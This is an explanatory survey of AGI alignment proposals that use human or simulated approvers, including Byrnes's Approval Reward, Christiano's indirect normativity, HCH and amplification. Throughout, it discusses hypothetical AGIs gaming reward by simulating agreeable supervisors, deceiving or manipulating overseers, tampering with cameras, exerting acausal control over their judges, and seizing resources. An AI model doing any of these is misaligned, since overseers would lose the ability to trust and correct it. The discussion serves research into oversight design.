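# Whether simulated humans, uploads and AI copies should count as approvers for an AGI

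## How an AGI could be made to seek approval, and who could give it

An artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do the full range of intellectual work that people do. Its designers have to decide what it will aim at, but nobody has managed to write down everything that people value. Some proposals therefore have the designers build the AGI to seek the approval of some person or group, or to let that approval guide its choices. Anyone whose approval is used this way is an approver. The approver may be an engineer in the same building, but some proposals use a simulated person or a copy of the AI itself, and then it is no longer obvious whose approval should count.

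Suppose a company rewards an AGI whenever its supervisors approve one of its plans, and the supervisors reject a plan. The AGI has a year of recordings of them at work and enough computing power to simulate one of them in detail. It does so, and the simulated supervisor approves the plan. This approval may be better advice than the refusal if the simulation is accurate and had more time to think than the real supervisor did. But if the AGI ran a thousand altered versions and kept the one that agreed, the approval is worthless as a judgement on the plan. Whether the simulated approval counts depends on what exactly the designers connected the reward to and whom they meant the AGI to answer to.

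### A reward for being thought well of

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a number called the reward after them, and shifts towards whatever brought high rewards. The reward can be negative, and the rule that computes it is called the reward function. Steven Byrnes, a researcher at the Astera Institute, works on "brain-like AGI", a possible future kind of system that would learn in roughly the way the brain does. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), he treats the reward function as a part of the source code that programmers can write however they like. He thinks choosing the reward function is by far the most important chance the makers of such an AGI will have to influence what it wants.

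Reward in this sense is a signal. *Social drives 1* (Byrnes, 2025) points out that when a hungry mouse eats cheese, the eating sets off reward signals in its brain, but the cheese itself is not a reward. Likewise, an AGI receives a number, not the supervisor's approval itself. The number comes from software that has registered something as approval, and the software can be mistaken.

According to Byrnes, the human brain also has a reward function, which makes pain bad, eating when hungry good, and dozens of other things good or bad. In 2025 he named one part of it Approval Reward, the part that makes it pleasant to be thought well of. *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (2025) gives the example of a conversation with Zoe in which each person is paying attention to the other. If Zoe seems to feel good, her companion feels good, and if she seems to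 feel bad, her companion feels bad. The companion comes to want Zoe to like them and what they are doing.

In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), Byrnes had already proposed a brain circuit that would produce this. It starts with innate brainstem detectors for things like faces and voices, which switch on a signal that another human is present or in mind. The signal briefly turns attention away from the companion's own bodily sensations. For that fraction of a second, any feeling the cortex (the part of the brain that holds learned knowledge) represents is one it associates with Zoe. A predictor that learned from the companion's own pleasure and displeasure then estimates how pleasant or unpleasant that feeling is. Two other factors turn this estimate into a reward. One marks Zoe as friend or enemy and sets the reward's sign, so that an enemy's pleasure feels bad. The other is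 a momentary jump in arousal, which scales the reward by how much seems to be at stake with Zoe.

This circuit fires most strongly when Zoe makes eye contact, turns to face her companion or says hello. She is reliably thinking about the companion at those moments, so the circuit produces a reward for approval even though nothing in it detects what she is thinking about. When she is thinking about something else, the same circuit produces what Byrnes calls Sympathy Reward, which is simply a wish for her to be happy.

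Byrnes once thought that the more a person liked or admired Zoe, the more they would want her approval. He now thinks this desire depends on how important she feels to them. Liking her still plays a smaller role, since it probably helps to mark her as a friend, and people we admire tend to feel important anyway. A boss's approval can therefore matter more to someone than the approval of a neighbour they like just as much. Byrnes reports that his nine-year-old constantly tries to impress his parents but cared very little about the admiration of a four-year-old who idolised him.

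The reward also arrives when Zoe is absent and her companion only imagines her reaction. *Social drives 1* explains this with a spider. A brain whose reward function responded only to the sight of a spider would soon learn to solve the problem by closing its eyes. Byrnes argues that human brains avoid this because a learned predictor triggers the reward signal whenever the current thought is similar enough to seeing the spider. The thought of Zoe's pleasure works in the same way. He guesses that Approval Reward fires thousands of times a day in most people, including when nobody is around. The imagined approver need not exist, and his examples in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026) include Jesus and cartoon characters.

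Byrnes presents all of this as a hypothesis. He is less confident about his account of particular instincts, which he calls "oversimplified at best", than about the general mechanisms, and the groups of neurons in the circuit are conjectural. The preprint edition, *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), still offers only a sketch. When a reader of *Social drives 1* suggested laboratory tests, such as recording face muscles while people think alternately of a rival's merits and faults, Byrnes answered that he could easily explain either result. The theory has therefore run little risk of refutation so far. People care what others think of them whether or not the proposed circuit is correct, but a plan to reproduce that concern in software depends on knowing how it works.

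### Putting the reward into a machine

Byrnes expects an AGI built on reinforcement learning to have no Approval Reward unless programmers write it into the reward function, which he says nobody yet knows how to do. Almost all reward functions in the research literature respond to outward events, whereas he thinks the human one also responds to thoughts. Large language models, by contrast, learn largely by imitating people, so they show some of the behaviour that Approval Reward produces in people. Optimists find this reassuring, while pessimists reply that the behaviour is fake or brittle and will break down as the models grow more powerful. This dispute matters more to those who expect language models to lead to AGI. Byrnes does not, so he leaves it to others.

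An ordinary reward for good conduct would not have the same effect. Byrnes predicts that if a programmer secretly presses a reward button each time a robot follows a rule, the robot will acquire something like a desire to be noticed following rules, with an underlying tendency toward deception. He expects it to have none of the pride that a person takes in behaving well unobserved. The company in the opening example has built this ordinary kind of reward.

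A deliberate attempt would need more, according to *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*. The AGI must have concepts of human feelings and use them when it thinks about a person. The programmers must be able to find and label those concepts from outside, and the concepts must trigger reward when the AGI uses them this way. Byrnes suggests plain conversation for this, in which someone asks the AGI to solve a problem, the AGI solves it, and the person says "great!" He expects hours of online video to teach sympathy at most, since the people on the screen have no attitude towards the AGI.

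The programmers could also choose whose approval the AGI cares about. Byrnes would do this with video classifiers, programs that recognise who or what appears in a video. But because a classifier relies on appearances, it could mistake a good enough rendering of the chosen supervisor for the real person. Human instincts make similar mistakes, and Byrnes gives the example of people feeling concern for the suffering of teddy bears.

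Choosing the right approver does not determine how the AGI tries to please that person. Approval always involves the person expressing it but only sometimes involves honesty, so Byrnes fears that the AGI would learn to make a good impression and would lie to do so. He would rather start from an innate dislike of confusion, which he thinks can grow into pride in being truthful. He keeps approval from real people as one of several motives in his plan, partly because it brings some respect for what people want.

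### Three kinds of artificial approver

A simulated human is any computed stand-in for a person, even if nobody runs the computation. A designer can mathematically define a person in good conditions for thinking and make the AGI's goal depend on what that person would conclude. This is a form of indirect normativity, which means defining an AI's goal in terms of what some person or process would conclude under better conditions, instead of listing values. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed such a definition in 2012. The AGI can reason about the answer without carrying out the computation, much as a mathematician can prove that an enormous number is even without writing out its digits.

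An upload, or whole brain emulation, is a running emulation of a particular person's brain, built from a scan. It would take in new information, remember yesterday's questions and perhaps tire of them. Byrnes thinks the technology is unlikely to arrive soon. He expects that even with a complete scan and a good understanding of the brain, getting an emulation to run at all would be slow and difficult, and avoiding dangerous long-term changes in its personality and disposition would be harder still. An upload that changed in this way would no longer be a reliable substitute for the person who agreed to the scan.

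The remaining kind is the AI copy, which is another instance of an AI model, or a close relative of it, that judges the model's work. Critics have to assess the quality of its judgements directly, because there is no human original whose opinion it could misrepresent.

Amplification strengthens an approver by letting it consult many copies of itself or AI assistants. A supervisor who cannot check a long plan alone might check it with a hundred helpers, each taking a part. In the 2010s, Christiano built a research programme on this idea called Iterated Distillation and Amplification, which aimed to produce agents that do only what their supervisors would want. Byrnes has always doubted that its algorithms would work well, but he thinks the aim is worth rescuing.

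### Three places for an approver

The approver's role in the design matters as much as what the approver is made of. In indirect normativity, the approver is part of the definition of the goal. The AGI aims at whatever the defined person would conclude, and nothing it does to anybody in the world changes that conclusion. Its difficulty is estimating the conclusion correctly.

An approver out in the world, such as a supervisor in an office or an upload on a server, is one the AGI can observe and act on. Byrnes discusses a 2018 analysis of this case by Abram Demski, another alignment researcher. Demski argued that an agent that maximises the output of a human evaluation has reason to deceive or manipulate the human, because a manipulated human also gives high marks.

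Demski's alternative, which he drew from Christiano, makes the approver part of how the agent evaluates plans. The approver judges each plan before the agent acts on it, so a plan to brainwash the approver would need approval from someone who has not yet been brainwashed. No living person could do this work. Byrnes estimates that one person considers several plans a second in daily life, or millions a year, and an AGI's plans would be in terms that no supervisor could read. The agent must therefore use a learned substitute for the person, so the approver in this design is always a simulated human, however crude.

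A simulated supervisor's approval means different things in different designs. If the real supervisors are the approvers, it is at best a prediction of their answer, and an AGI that collects reward for it has found a flaw in the reward function. If the design uses a learned model of the supervisor to vet plans, the AGI is meant to consult a simulation, and the concern is whether it consulted the model it was supposed to use. If the design defines approval as what a specified person would conclude, the simulation's approval is evidence about that conclusion, and is good evidence only to the extent that the simulation matches the definition.

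### Interests and approval

People discussing simulated humans often confuse whose interests matter with whose approval steers the agent. A being whose interests matter for its own sake is a moral patient, whether or not it has a say in decisions. An infant, for example, is a moral patient but cannot assess a plan. A cartoon character has no interests, but it still influences the actions of someone who tries to live up to it.

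Byrnes's two rewards separate in the same way. He writes that sympathy "should" track the set of moral patients, using quotation marks because he takes no position on how anyone could establish that set. An AGI with only Sympathy Reward might strap people to tables on heroin drips to maximise their pleasure, disregarding their protests. An AGI that wanted only admiration might turn people into adoring fans and then alter their brains to feel more adulation than any human can now feel. It would then have endless approval from people it had badly wronged.

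A designer has to decide both whose approval an AGI seeks and whose welfare it protects, and the answer to one question can implicitly settle the other. Byrnes is inclined to tune an AGI to care about people and not about animals, and to let animals fare well to the extent that people want it. He adds that people by and large do want it when it requires no sacrifice from them. Animals would then have no standing of their own, and the approvers' wishes would decide how they fare when kindness does require sacrifice. Uploads could end up in the same position if they can suffer and nobody consults them. An approver can also have no welfare to protect, since indirect normativity gives the final say to a definition that is never run and has no experiences. One school of thought starts from interests and argues that uploads and AI copies may have a claim of their own to be counted.

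Four other views concern whose approval would be a good guide. One is that a simulated human's considered judgement should decide, since a simulation can have the time and information that real supervisors lack. Another is that many copies of a supervisor should work together, since they could check work too large for any one of them. A third is that the agent should imagine a person whose disapproval would count against a bad plan before the agent acted on it. The last is that only people the agent did not make should count as approvers, because an agent that can make its own approvers has a reason to make agreeable ones.

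## The view that a simulated human's considered judgement should decide

The people who supervise an AGI will often be hurried, sometimes biased, and easy to mislead about plans they cannot fully read. If one of them had centuries to think and unlimited computing power, she should reach better conclusions. On this view, those conclusions should guide the AGI. They are still hers, so by deferring to them she defers to what she would think without those limits. People do something similar when they put off a hard decision until they have slept.

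Another argument for this view is urgency. In *Formalizing Value Extrapolation* (2012), Paul Christiano wrote that people under threat of catastrophe do well to concentrate on avoiding death and to leave what philosophy they can to someone with more time. The designers would not have to settle what morality is before they switched the AGI on. A commenter on *25 min talk on metaethical ai with questions from stuart*, which presents a rival design, liked that Christiano's design commits to less about meta-ethics, the study of what moral claims are and what could make them true. The designers also would not have to infer a person's values from her behaviour, which mixes what she wants with the mistakes she makes in pursuing it. A model of the whole person contains both, and the simulated person can sort them out herself.

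### Christiano's definition of 2012

In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) formulated the idea mathematically. He did not think it adequately solved the problem of controlling an AI. He claimed that, as far as he knew, it was the first precisely specified goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions. The shorter post adds that nobody would want to run an AI with these values, but that a precise proposal lets critics make fairly concrete objections.

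The definition starts from data about a particular person, such as images of her brain at work. H, the mathematical stand-in for her, is the simplest model of the data, meaning roughly the shortest program that reproduces them. One version puts her in a closed room and fits the model to everything that goes in and comes out, though Christiano later decided that the room was unnecessary. Finding H would require a brute-force search through possible models that no real computer could finish, but the definition only requires that the search have an answer.

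H then sits down at T, an imaginary computer with unlimited memory and speed. Either the standard mathematical description of a Turing machine (an idealised computer with an endless tape for its memory) or a formal specification of the programming language Python running with unlimited memory would define T precisely enough. If H started a program that never ends, the definition would have no output. T could prevent most such accidents by cutting off anything that would take more than, say, a million years. But Christiano wanted H to be able to run computations of any length eventually, and no general method can tell a very long computation from an endless one. A commenter suggested giving T an instruction that determines whether a program ever ends. A definition may include such an instruction even though no machine could carry it out.

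When H has finished, she returns a single number, U, which the AGI tries to make as large as possible. U takes no input, though one reader mistook it for a formula that grades a description of the universe. The AGI can still affect U, even though U may look as fixed as the thousandth digit of pi, because H can include the AGI in her calculation. She might use T to simulate the AGI's world, find out what the AGI does there, and return a high number if things go well. The AGI's decision would then help determine U. Christiano hoped this would give H detailed control, letting her, for instance, encourage the AGI to replace itself with a different sort of agent.

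The AGI does not run the simulation that defines U, so it would have to form well-founded beliefs about U without computing it. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023), a critical blog post, compares this to estimating the number of primes below 2^(2^100). Nobody could count them, but the prime number theorem gives a close estimate. Christiano argued that if the AGI can carry out any reasoning that people can, it will avoid whatever people suspect would be bad according to U, such as torturing humans.

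### Centuries alone with a computer

Readers of the 2012 post doubted that H would stay fit to judge. One wrote that someone locked in a box to answer a moral question might become resentful, develop a mental illness after the first ten years, or give the wrong answer out of spite. Christiano replied that with unlimited computing power, H would begin by making herself an extremely pleasant place to work. She could also create colleagues, he wrote, by emulating herself and others or by reconstructing people from simulations of worlds like Earth.

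H would have to build a society of simulated people, keep it productive and stop everyone's values from drifting, including her own, before she had any help. A commenter judged this far too hard for one person. Another pointed out that someone in complete control of her surroundings could easily sink into artificial pleasures and put off the task forever. Small early choices about the environment might also change her character, and through it every later choice. If she searched for colleagues by simulating whole worlds, some of those worlds would be full of suffering, and a decent person would refuse to create them. Nobody actually suffers if the simulation is hypothetical and never run. If the AGI did run such simulations to learn the answer, it might mistreat beings that merit moral consideration. *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) identifies such mistreatment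 as one of two dangers that AI development should avoid.

Christiano himself worried that H would soon work out from the impossible computer in front of her that she was in a hypothetical situation. He expected that in her place, his views about the moral importance of hypothetical people would change. A related objection is that if people's real values turn out to be largely selfish, H and her colleagues will eventually discover this and direct the AGI to serve them instead of the biological people who built it. A supervisor may have excellent reasons to trust her own judgement after a week's reflection, but those reasons weaken as the person reflecting acquires different company, powers and possibly interests.

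### Influence without contact

This design is attractive because it would remove the AGI's incentive to fabricate approvers. Suppose the company in the opening example had managed to give its AGI the goal of maximising U. The AGI could still simulate a thousand altered supervisors and keep the one that agreed with it, but this would not change U, because U depends on H and earlier recordings fix who H is. The agreeable copy would only be a bad estimate of H, and an AGI that relied on it would be wrong about what its goal required. Bribing or replacing the living woman who was recorded would not change U either.

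This protection holds only if the AGI has U as its goal. Christiano's readers imagined programmers writing the goal into the AGI's code. If the AGI is instead trained by reinforcement, fabricated approval might still trigger the reward.

An AGI might be able to exploit even a correctly installed goal. Wei Dai, a frequent writer on decision theory, asked whether the AGI could use "acausal control" over H, meaning influence that works through her predictions about the AGI and needs no contact with her. Suppose H is choosing between a demanding rule for computing U and a lax rule that almost any conduct would satisfy. She predicts what the AGI would do under each. If she correctly predicts that it would do something dreadful under the demanding rule, she may choose the lax one to prevent that. The AGI would then have an easy goal without having sent her a message. Dai came to think this a strong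 argument against indirect normativity in general, whatever H is supposed to output.

Another participant replied that the AGI has no control over H if H does not listen to it, so she should accept no input and hand over her result blind. "Boxing" an AI normally means confining it so that it cannot influence the outside world, but here the people inside the computation would be keeping the AI out. On this view, H should also not simulate the outer AGI, for the same reason she should not simulate any other unfriendly AI, so Dai had found no additional problem.

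H cannot ignore the AGI forever and still return a useful number. Christiano wrote that once the people inside are powerful enough they let the AGI in, "because this is how you control it". They could even watch it reasoning about them when they decide how to reward it. The participant who had answered Dai then said that the AGI should be able to affect the final number but should have no influence over the researchers who write the formula for it. Another commenter called this a rule of caution that the simulated researchers might drop once they thought they understood enough theory. The defence therefore depends on the simulated researchers judging correctly when it is safe to start thinking about the AGI.

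The same discussion describes the proposal as a trade. The AGI can act in the real world but cares only about a number returned by people in a hypothetical world, who care about the real world but cannot affect it. Ideally, the AGI makes the real world a very good place and they return a high number in exchange. Each side has to predict the other for this to work, so if the hypothetical people refused to think about the AGI at all, they would end the trade along with the threats.

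*An argument against indirect normativity*, a later post, withheld its central argument. A commenter who knew the argument agreed that it identified a weakness, and hinted that it combined Christiano's idea with "basilisks", ideas that supposedly harm anyone who thinks them through. Readers cannot assess the argument without seeing it, but the hint suggests that what H thinks about could be another source of danger.

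The definition could also fail at its first step by picking out a mind that is not the person's. Many models fit any finite set of data, and one of them might reproduce every brain image and recorded answer yet differ from her in conditions the data never covered, such as centuries with an unlimited computer. Christiano was not much troubled by small errors, because a slightly garbled model of a brain makes bad predictions and observations soon rule it out. His reply does not help against a model whose predictions are deliberately made accurate. A search through all programs includes short ones that describe entire universes, some of which may have intelligent inhabitants. If they worked out that somebody was using their universe as a model of a human brain, they could reproduce her recorded data correctly and then answer however they liked where the data stopped. More data would not expose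 them, since they would match that too. Nobody knows whether such a program would be shorter than a faithful model of her brain. If it were, the inhabitants would set U, and the AGI would be serving a fabricated approver that it had no part in making. Schemes such as QACI, which define a goal by what a person would have answered to a different question, also have to pick the right person out of data.

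### Whether the AGI could work out the answer

A definition that nobody can corrupt is of little use if the AGI cannot work out which outcomes rank highly under it. One commenter tested Christiano's argument about torture by replacing the brain data in the formula with a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from the data that nobody can feasibly turn back into them. The definition then begins with a search for the data that match the hash, and if the hash is long enough, H and U stay the same. People who know where the hash came from can still infer that torture probably ranks low under U, but an AGI that has only the formula cannot. It is therefore unsafe to assume that the AGI can do all the reasoning that people can.

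The reply was that the AGI could notice how well humans predict one another and borrow their models, or simply ask them. The commenter doubted both. An early AGI might have roughly the computing power needed for an ordinary brain emulation, which seemed too little to turn raw brain images into a usable model of a person. And nobody knew how to define torture formally, so the AGI could hardly ask people about it. This second doubt is somewhat weaker now than in 2012, because AI systems trained on human writing capture much of what people mean by such words. But they would still need to recognise that a formula about an endless search refers to a human being.

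Meanwhile the AGI would be powerful and unsure of its goal, and it might seize as many resources as it could to compute U. One participant coined the name "eventually-Friendly AI" for a system whose goal is correct but so complicated that it may do great damage before it finds out what the goal is. Another replied that an AGI clever enough to see that taking over the world would serve U should also see that it ought to do so without destroying anything. That participant was more worried that an AGI starting with a realistic amount of computing power would never manage to do anything.

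### From hypothetical people to future ones

Christiano later proposed that the reflecting person judge actions instead of possible worlds. A standard utility function assigns a number U(w) to each possible world w, here the value he would put on w after an idealised process of reflection. To act on it, an AI must choose the action a with the highest expected value of U(w) given that it does a. That requires a probability distribution over worlds and an account of what "given that it does a" means, and philosophers dispute both. In *Indirect decision theory*, a post on his AI control blog, he instead defines U′(a) as how good he would judge the action a to be after the same reflection. The AI then takes the action with the highest expected U′(a).

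Whoever does the reflecting can settle the disputed questions in the process, and the AI should behave sensibly while it is uncertain about the answers. Actions are also "close to home", whereas a person might have to change a great deal before she could evaluate a whole possible world. She needs to understand each action's consequences only as well as the AI does, since a consequence that the AI cannot anticipate cannot guide its choice. Christiano left open whether powerful AI systems will have an internal structure that suits such a rule.

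A larger change came from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded. ARC's *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021) starts with an AI that predicts what security cameras will show. Some plans would involve tampering with the cameras so that they show happy people whatever is really happening. The AI's prediction model may contain information about this tampering, and the research problem is to train the AI to report such information. *Eliciting latent knowledge* also considers how people could use truthful answers to choose between actions if researchers solved this problem. They could not just ask the AI how good an action's consequences would be, because the methods ARC hoped for would answer clear questions that people can understand, and judging the distant future would require facts that the AI could not explain to anybody alive today.

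The report therefore defines utility through a chain of delegation. A person today leaves the judgement to somebody in a possible future who is better placed to make it. That person can delegate further, until someone can say how things should go. The AI has to predict what these people would say, much as the 2012 AGI had to predict H. Unlike H, they live in the real world, under the AI's protection, and have no imaginary computer.

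When asked, Christiano gave two main reasons for the change. His chief concern, which critics had raised in 2012, was that an AI could be capable of acquiring power but unable to reason about the old definition. The new definition requires only predictions about people that the AI should find easy, and predictions about the future that any power-seeking AI should be able to make. His lesser concern was that the old definition consulted people in circumstances very unlike any real person's, and that they might therefore reach bad conclusions, or at least different ones from ours. Ideally, nobody in the chain would be able to tell that they were there to define a utility function.

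The questioner objected that the last person in the chain might live in a future so improbable and strange that the AI has no reason to be good at predicting it, and that this person would also be busy with their own life. If researchers got round this by putting a copy of the person in a virtual room and briefing it on our situation, the copy would know that its world was not real, which would bring back the earlier problem.

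Christiano's answer was to keep the delegates very similar to people who will actually exist and to ask each of them only what they want their own future to look like. The AI then predicts whether it could deliver what they want. If it fails in some possible future, for example because it gathered too few resources early on, it treats the path to that future as bad and takes another. The people in that possible future never learn that their disappointment counted against the course of events that produced them.

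He did not think the strongest form of this would work. Wiser people might realise that something in their past had gone wrong and keep quiet about it, because reporting it would mean that their own world never existed. More generally, people might look for signs that a possible future was theirs and then prefer it. The AI could then no longer learn from their answers that it should have acted differently, so it would lose its reason to gather resources for them. He thought any fix would mean giving up the separation between the judges and the AI's conduct, and this separation removes the incentive to manipulate the judges. He thought rival ways of defining values either had worse versions of the problem or avoided it only by being vague.

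ARC's 2021 design answers the objection about strange hypothetical minds, but it loses some of the earlier design's protection. In the earlier design, H computes U, and no future person has a personal stake in the result, apart from the selfishness problem. ARC's delegates have a personal stake because their existence depends on the verdict.

### Whether the conclusion should count

Some critics would object to the plan even if every technical part of it worked. *Extrapolating values without outsourcing*, a reply to Christiano's post, argues that he formalised how to hand the problem to a group of uploads but did not address the problem itself. It proposes using neuroscience to find the procedure by which humans actually decide, improving that procedure by its own standards, and giving the AI the result. A commenter on Christiano's post likened his plan to fighting global warming by building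 a city on the moon whose inhabitants would work on global warming. The objection is strong if living people could do the same philosophy in time, but Christiano's argument from urgency assumes that they cannot.

*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* argues that the designers would also make moral choices while believing they were making technical ones. For example, a hungry person reasons badly and gives less to others, so a good model of moral thinking might leave hunger out. But people's sympathy may rest partly on knowing what it is like to go hungry, so perhaps the model should feel hunger but make no decisions until it has eaten. Over hundreds of simulated years, such choices could change the outcome a great deal, and so could the decision when to stop. The post grants that H's views might eventually settle, or that one moral theory might stand out so clearly that nearly every patient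 thinker would find it, but it does not consider this likely enough to stake the future on. If H ended up with a function that was only close to the right one, an AGI that maximised it could produce a world very different from the one the right function favours.

Somebody also has to choose the person, and the post expresses doubt that anyone should accept a "philosopher-sovereign", however long she has reflected. It tentatively favours coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal to work from what humanity as a whole would want if it knew more and had thought further. This would answer the objection that one person rules, but the designers would still have to decide how to model people and how long to let them think.

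Another objection is that people can already name ways the reflection could go wrong, such as social pressure among the simulated colleagues. To recognise these as failures, they must have some idea of good values that doesn't depend on what the process outputs, so good values can't be defined as its output. H and her colleagues could guard against the same dangers, which may make her judgement more reliable. But it would still only be evidence about what is good, and a designer who made it the AGI's final goal would have no way to correct it if it turned out to be wrong.

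*On the limits of idealized values* makes a similar objection to philosophical views on which what is valuable for a person depends on what an idealised version of them would want. It argues that this idea is circular and indeterminate in places, and doubts that it can supply a privileged standard. It still accepts that people can be mistaken about how to get what they already value, and that they can choose how much authority to give to various processes and hypothetical beings. On this reading, a supervisor who defers to H is making her own choice, and another supervisor could reasonably give H less weight or pick a different H.

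ARC's later position leaves more of that choice to living people. *How is ARC planning to use ELK* reproduces a statement from ARC's side that its alignment work is no substitute for people deciding how they want to reflect and what they value. The statement's author wants AI to give people the time and safety to do so and to keep their options open meanwhile. The author also thinks people should decide when and how AI joins in, and writes that every proposal they had seen for replacing the ordinary process of moral deliberation seemed "really bad".

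## The view that copies of a supervisor can judge together

A person who thinks alone for centuries may end up with priorities that nobody alive would recognise. Copies of her could do the same amount of thinking without that risk. If a question needs a thousand hours, a thousand copies could each spend an hour on it, and none would be away from ordinary life long enough to change much. This view grew out of a simpler idea of Christiano's, in which an AI tries to work out what one person would approve of.

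### An agent that asks what its overseer would approve

In *Approval directed agents*, an essay on Arbital, Christiano imagines a supervisor called Hugh and an AI agent called Arthur. Before acting, Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each possible action if he considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Hugh, whom Christiano calls the overseer, is the approver in this design. He seldom has to actually rate anything, so he can oversee many agents at once and still have his day free.

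The rule is the same as the one that uses U′(a), but the reflection can be much shorter. Christiano suggests asking what Hugh would say after a few hours at his desk under completely normal conditions. He thinks this is unlikely to change Hugh's values or convince him that he lives in a simulation.

How Hugh rates actions matters as much as how long he thinks. Suppose Arthur must decide whether to drive across a bridge that he thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing, and he believes Hugh knows whether it will hold. If Hugh gives the best action a rating of 1 and everything else 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and staying put has 0.01, so Arthur crosses. To prevent this, Christiano proposes that Hugh mark down any crossing that Arthur did not know to be safe, and penalise a fatal crossing far more than needless caution.

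Christiano expects such an agent to fail gently. If Hugh is apathetic and rates actions carelessly, Arthur becomes lackadaisical, whereas an AI with a slightly wrong goal might work against its users. The exception is when the designers accidentally specify a different overseer with its own aims. That overseer would have a reason to approve only what looks reasonable to Hugh, so that he doesn't notice the mistake and correct it. Christiano thought a faulty definition of Hugh was unlikely to describe another intelligent being by accident. But Hugh can also approve a change of overseer, and a commenter warned that a manipulator would only have to persuade him once.

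In *Possibility of act-based agents*, IssaRice collects two further doubts. Arthur still maximises something, so he may try to trick Hugh into giving high ratings. The best way to predict Hugh may also involve creating goal-seeking processes inside Arthur, which could eventually take over. Christiano answers partly by having Arthur choose the steps of his own thinking by Hugh's approval too, since Hugh would not approve of a search for errors in his own ratings. Arthur also looks for good single actions, so each step of a plan to brainwash Hugh would need a high rating by itself. IssaRice notes that this protection depends on what counts as a single action.

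### Why the overseer needs help

Arthur acts only on plans that look good both to him and to Hugh, so the less able of the two limits what he can do. If Arthur finds a brilliant chess move that Hugh would think a blunder, he does not play it. *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* gives the example of an AI working on futuristic nanotechnology that considers exploring "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances". The phrase is invented, and a model of today's supervisor would not understand it. An agent limited in this way may be safe, but its owners will be tempted to replace it with one that can act without the supervisor's approval.

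However, as with U′(a), Hugh only needs to understand an action's consequences as well as Arthur does. In Arbital's *Act based agents*, Christiano concludes that users must be roughly the intellectual peers of their AI systems, though a person could take a few days to evaluate a decision that an AI makes in seconds. Hugh must therefore become more capable as Arthur does. Christiano plans to start with a simple agent and an ordinary overseer, then use each agent to help oversee the next.

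### The tree of copies

HCH, which stands for "Humans Consulting HCH", is Christiano's definition of what Hugh could conclude with unlimited help of this kind. Suppose Hugh has a machine that answers any question exactly as he would if he had the same machine. HCH(Q) is the machine's answer to a question Q. It is the answer of a copy of Hugh, who can consult further copies, and so on. The process works if each copy answers the questions he can manage and splits the others into easier ones. It would never end if every copy passed his question on unchanged.

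Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, sketch how someone might divide up a choice between two designs for a city's public transport. With invented figures, a small tree for this choice could work as follows. Hugh asks three copies of himself which design is more useful, which costs less and which is riskier. Each copy asks three further copies. The copy working on cost learns from them that:

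- construction would cost 2.0 billion for design A and 2.4 billion for design B;
- thirty years of maintenance would cost 1.5 billion for A and 0.7 billion for B;
- disruption during the building work would cost 0.1 billion for A and 0.2 billion for B.

He adds these up and tells Hugh that A costs 3.6 billion and B costs 3.3 billion. The other two copies report that the designs are about equally useful and equally risky, so Hugh chooses B. If Hugh and the twelve copies each spent an hour, the decision took thirteen hours of thought, though nobody thought for longer than an hour. With ten levels of copies instead of two, the tree would contain 88,573 people, including Hugh.

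### Approximating the tree with trained models

Nobody can make perfect copies of Hugh, so iterated amplification and distillation tries to train a model that answers as the tree would. *Problems with Amplification/Distillation*, a critical post, states the procedure in one line:

A[n+1] = Distil(Amplify(H, A[n]))

H is now the living human, Hugh, and A[n] is the AI agent after n rounds. Amplify(H, A[n]) is Hugh working with several copies of that agent. Distil means training a new, faster agent to give the same answers as this team.

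The first agent, A[0], answers at random, so Hugh ignores it, and A[1] learns to imitate him working alone. In the next round he can hand sub-questions to copies of A[1], and A[2] learns to imitate Hugh with one level of helpers. When Hugh works with copies of A[2], the team approximates the two levels of the transport example, and A[3] learns to give that team's answers directly. Each round adds a level to the tree. The final agent need not split questions up, because it is trained to reproduce the team's answers without the division of labour behind them.

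*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) compares this with AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. AlphaGo Zero repeatedly searched for good moves and then trained its network to find such moves without searching, for 1,960 rounds by the paper's estimate. After 36 hours it was better than the version that had trained for months and beaten the champion Lee Sedol. According to the paper, a similar process for language models is a plausible route to much more powerful AI. But the rules of Go determined whether AlphaGo Zero had won. In Christiano's scheme the only standard is Hugh's judgement of how to divide questions and combine answers, so nothing outside the process reveals when that judgement has gone wrong.

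### The 2018 experiments

Christiano and colleagues tested the training method on five small computational puzzles. In one, a rule sends each of 64 items to another, and the agent must say where an item ends up after many applications of the rule. The agent can find where twelve applications lead by asking where six lead and then where six more lead from there. The other four puzzles were evaluating a chain of variable assignments, adding up the values of a function that match a pattern, finding the shortest path through a network, and finding the label attached to a group of connected points.

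A hand-written algorithm divided the questions in Hugh's place. To avoid running it constantly, the researchers trained a second model to predict how it would divide a question and combine the answers, and this model helped produce most of the training data. They compared the result with an agent trained on the correct answers.

Their agent learned all five tasks with at most a modest slowdown, using about twice as much computation per question. It trained without the correct answers to the hard questions. The algorithm used between 6,000 and 24,000 queries per task, while the comparison agent needed tens of millions of correct answers. If the same holds for real work, Hugh could teach an AI how to approach a problem with far less effort than he would need to solve enough examples for it.

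Accuracy also fell as questions got deeper. The agent was always less accurate than the team it imitated. The team was slightly less accurate at each level than the agent was one level shallower, because each right answer required several right answers from that shallower level.

The experiments did not test whether people can break interesting real-world tasks into parts, as Christiano and colleagues acknowledge. They were optimistic because copies need to do only slightly better together than alone. If ten agents do 10% better than one, the next agent can learn from them. Copies can also work one after another, and they have no careers or office politics to manage.

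### What researchers have tried since

The aim of this view has survived better than its method. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses the term "amplified oversight" for a family of techniques meant to judge an AI's output as well as a human who understood all the AI's reasons for it and could reflect without limit. The paper treats as a hypothesis the claim that hard questions reduce to ones people can supervise.

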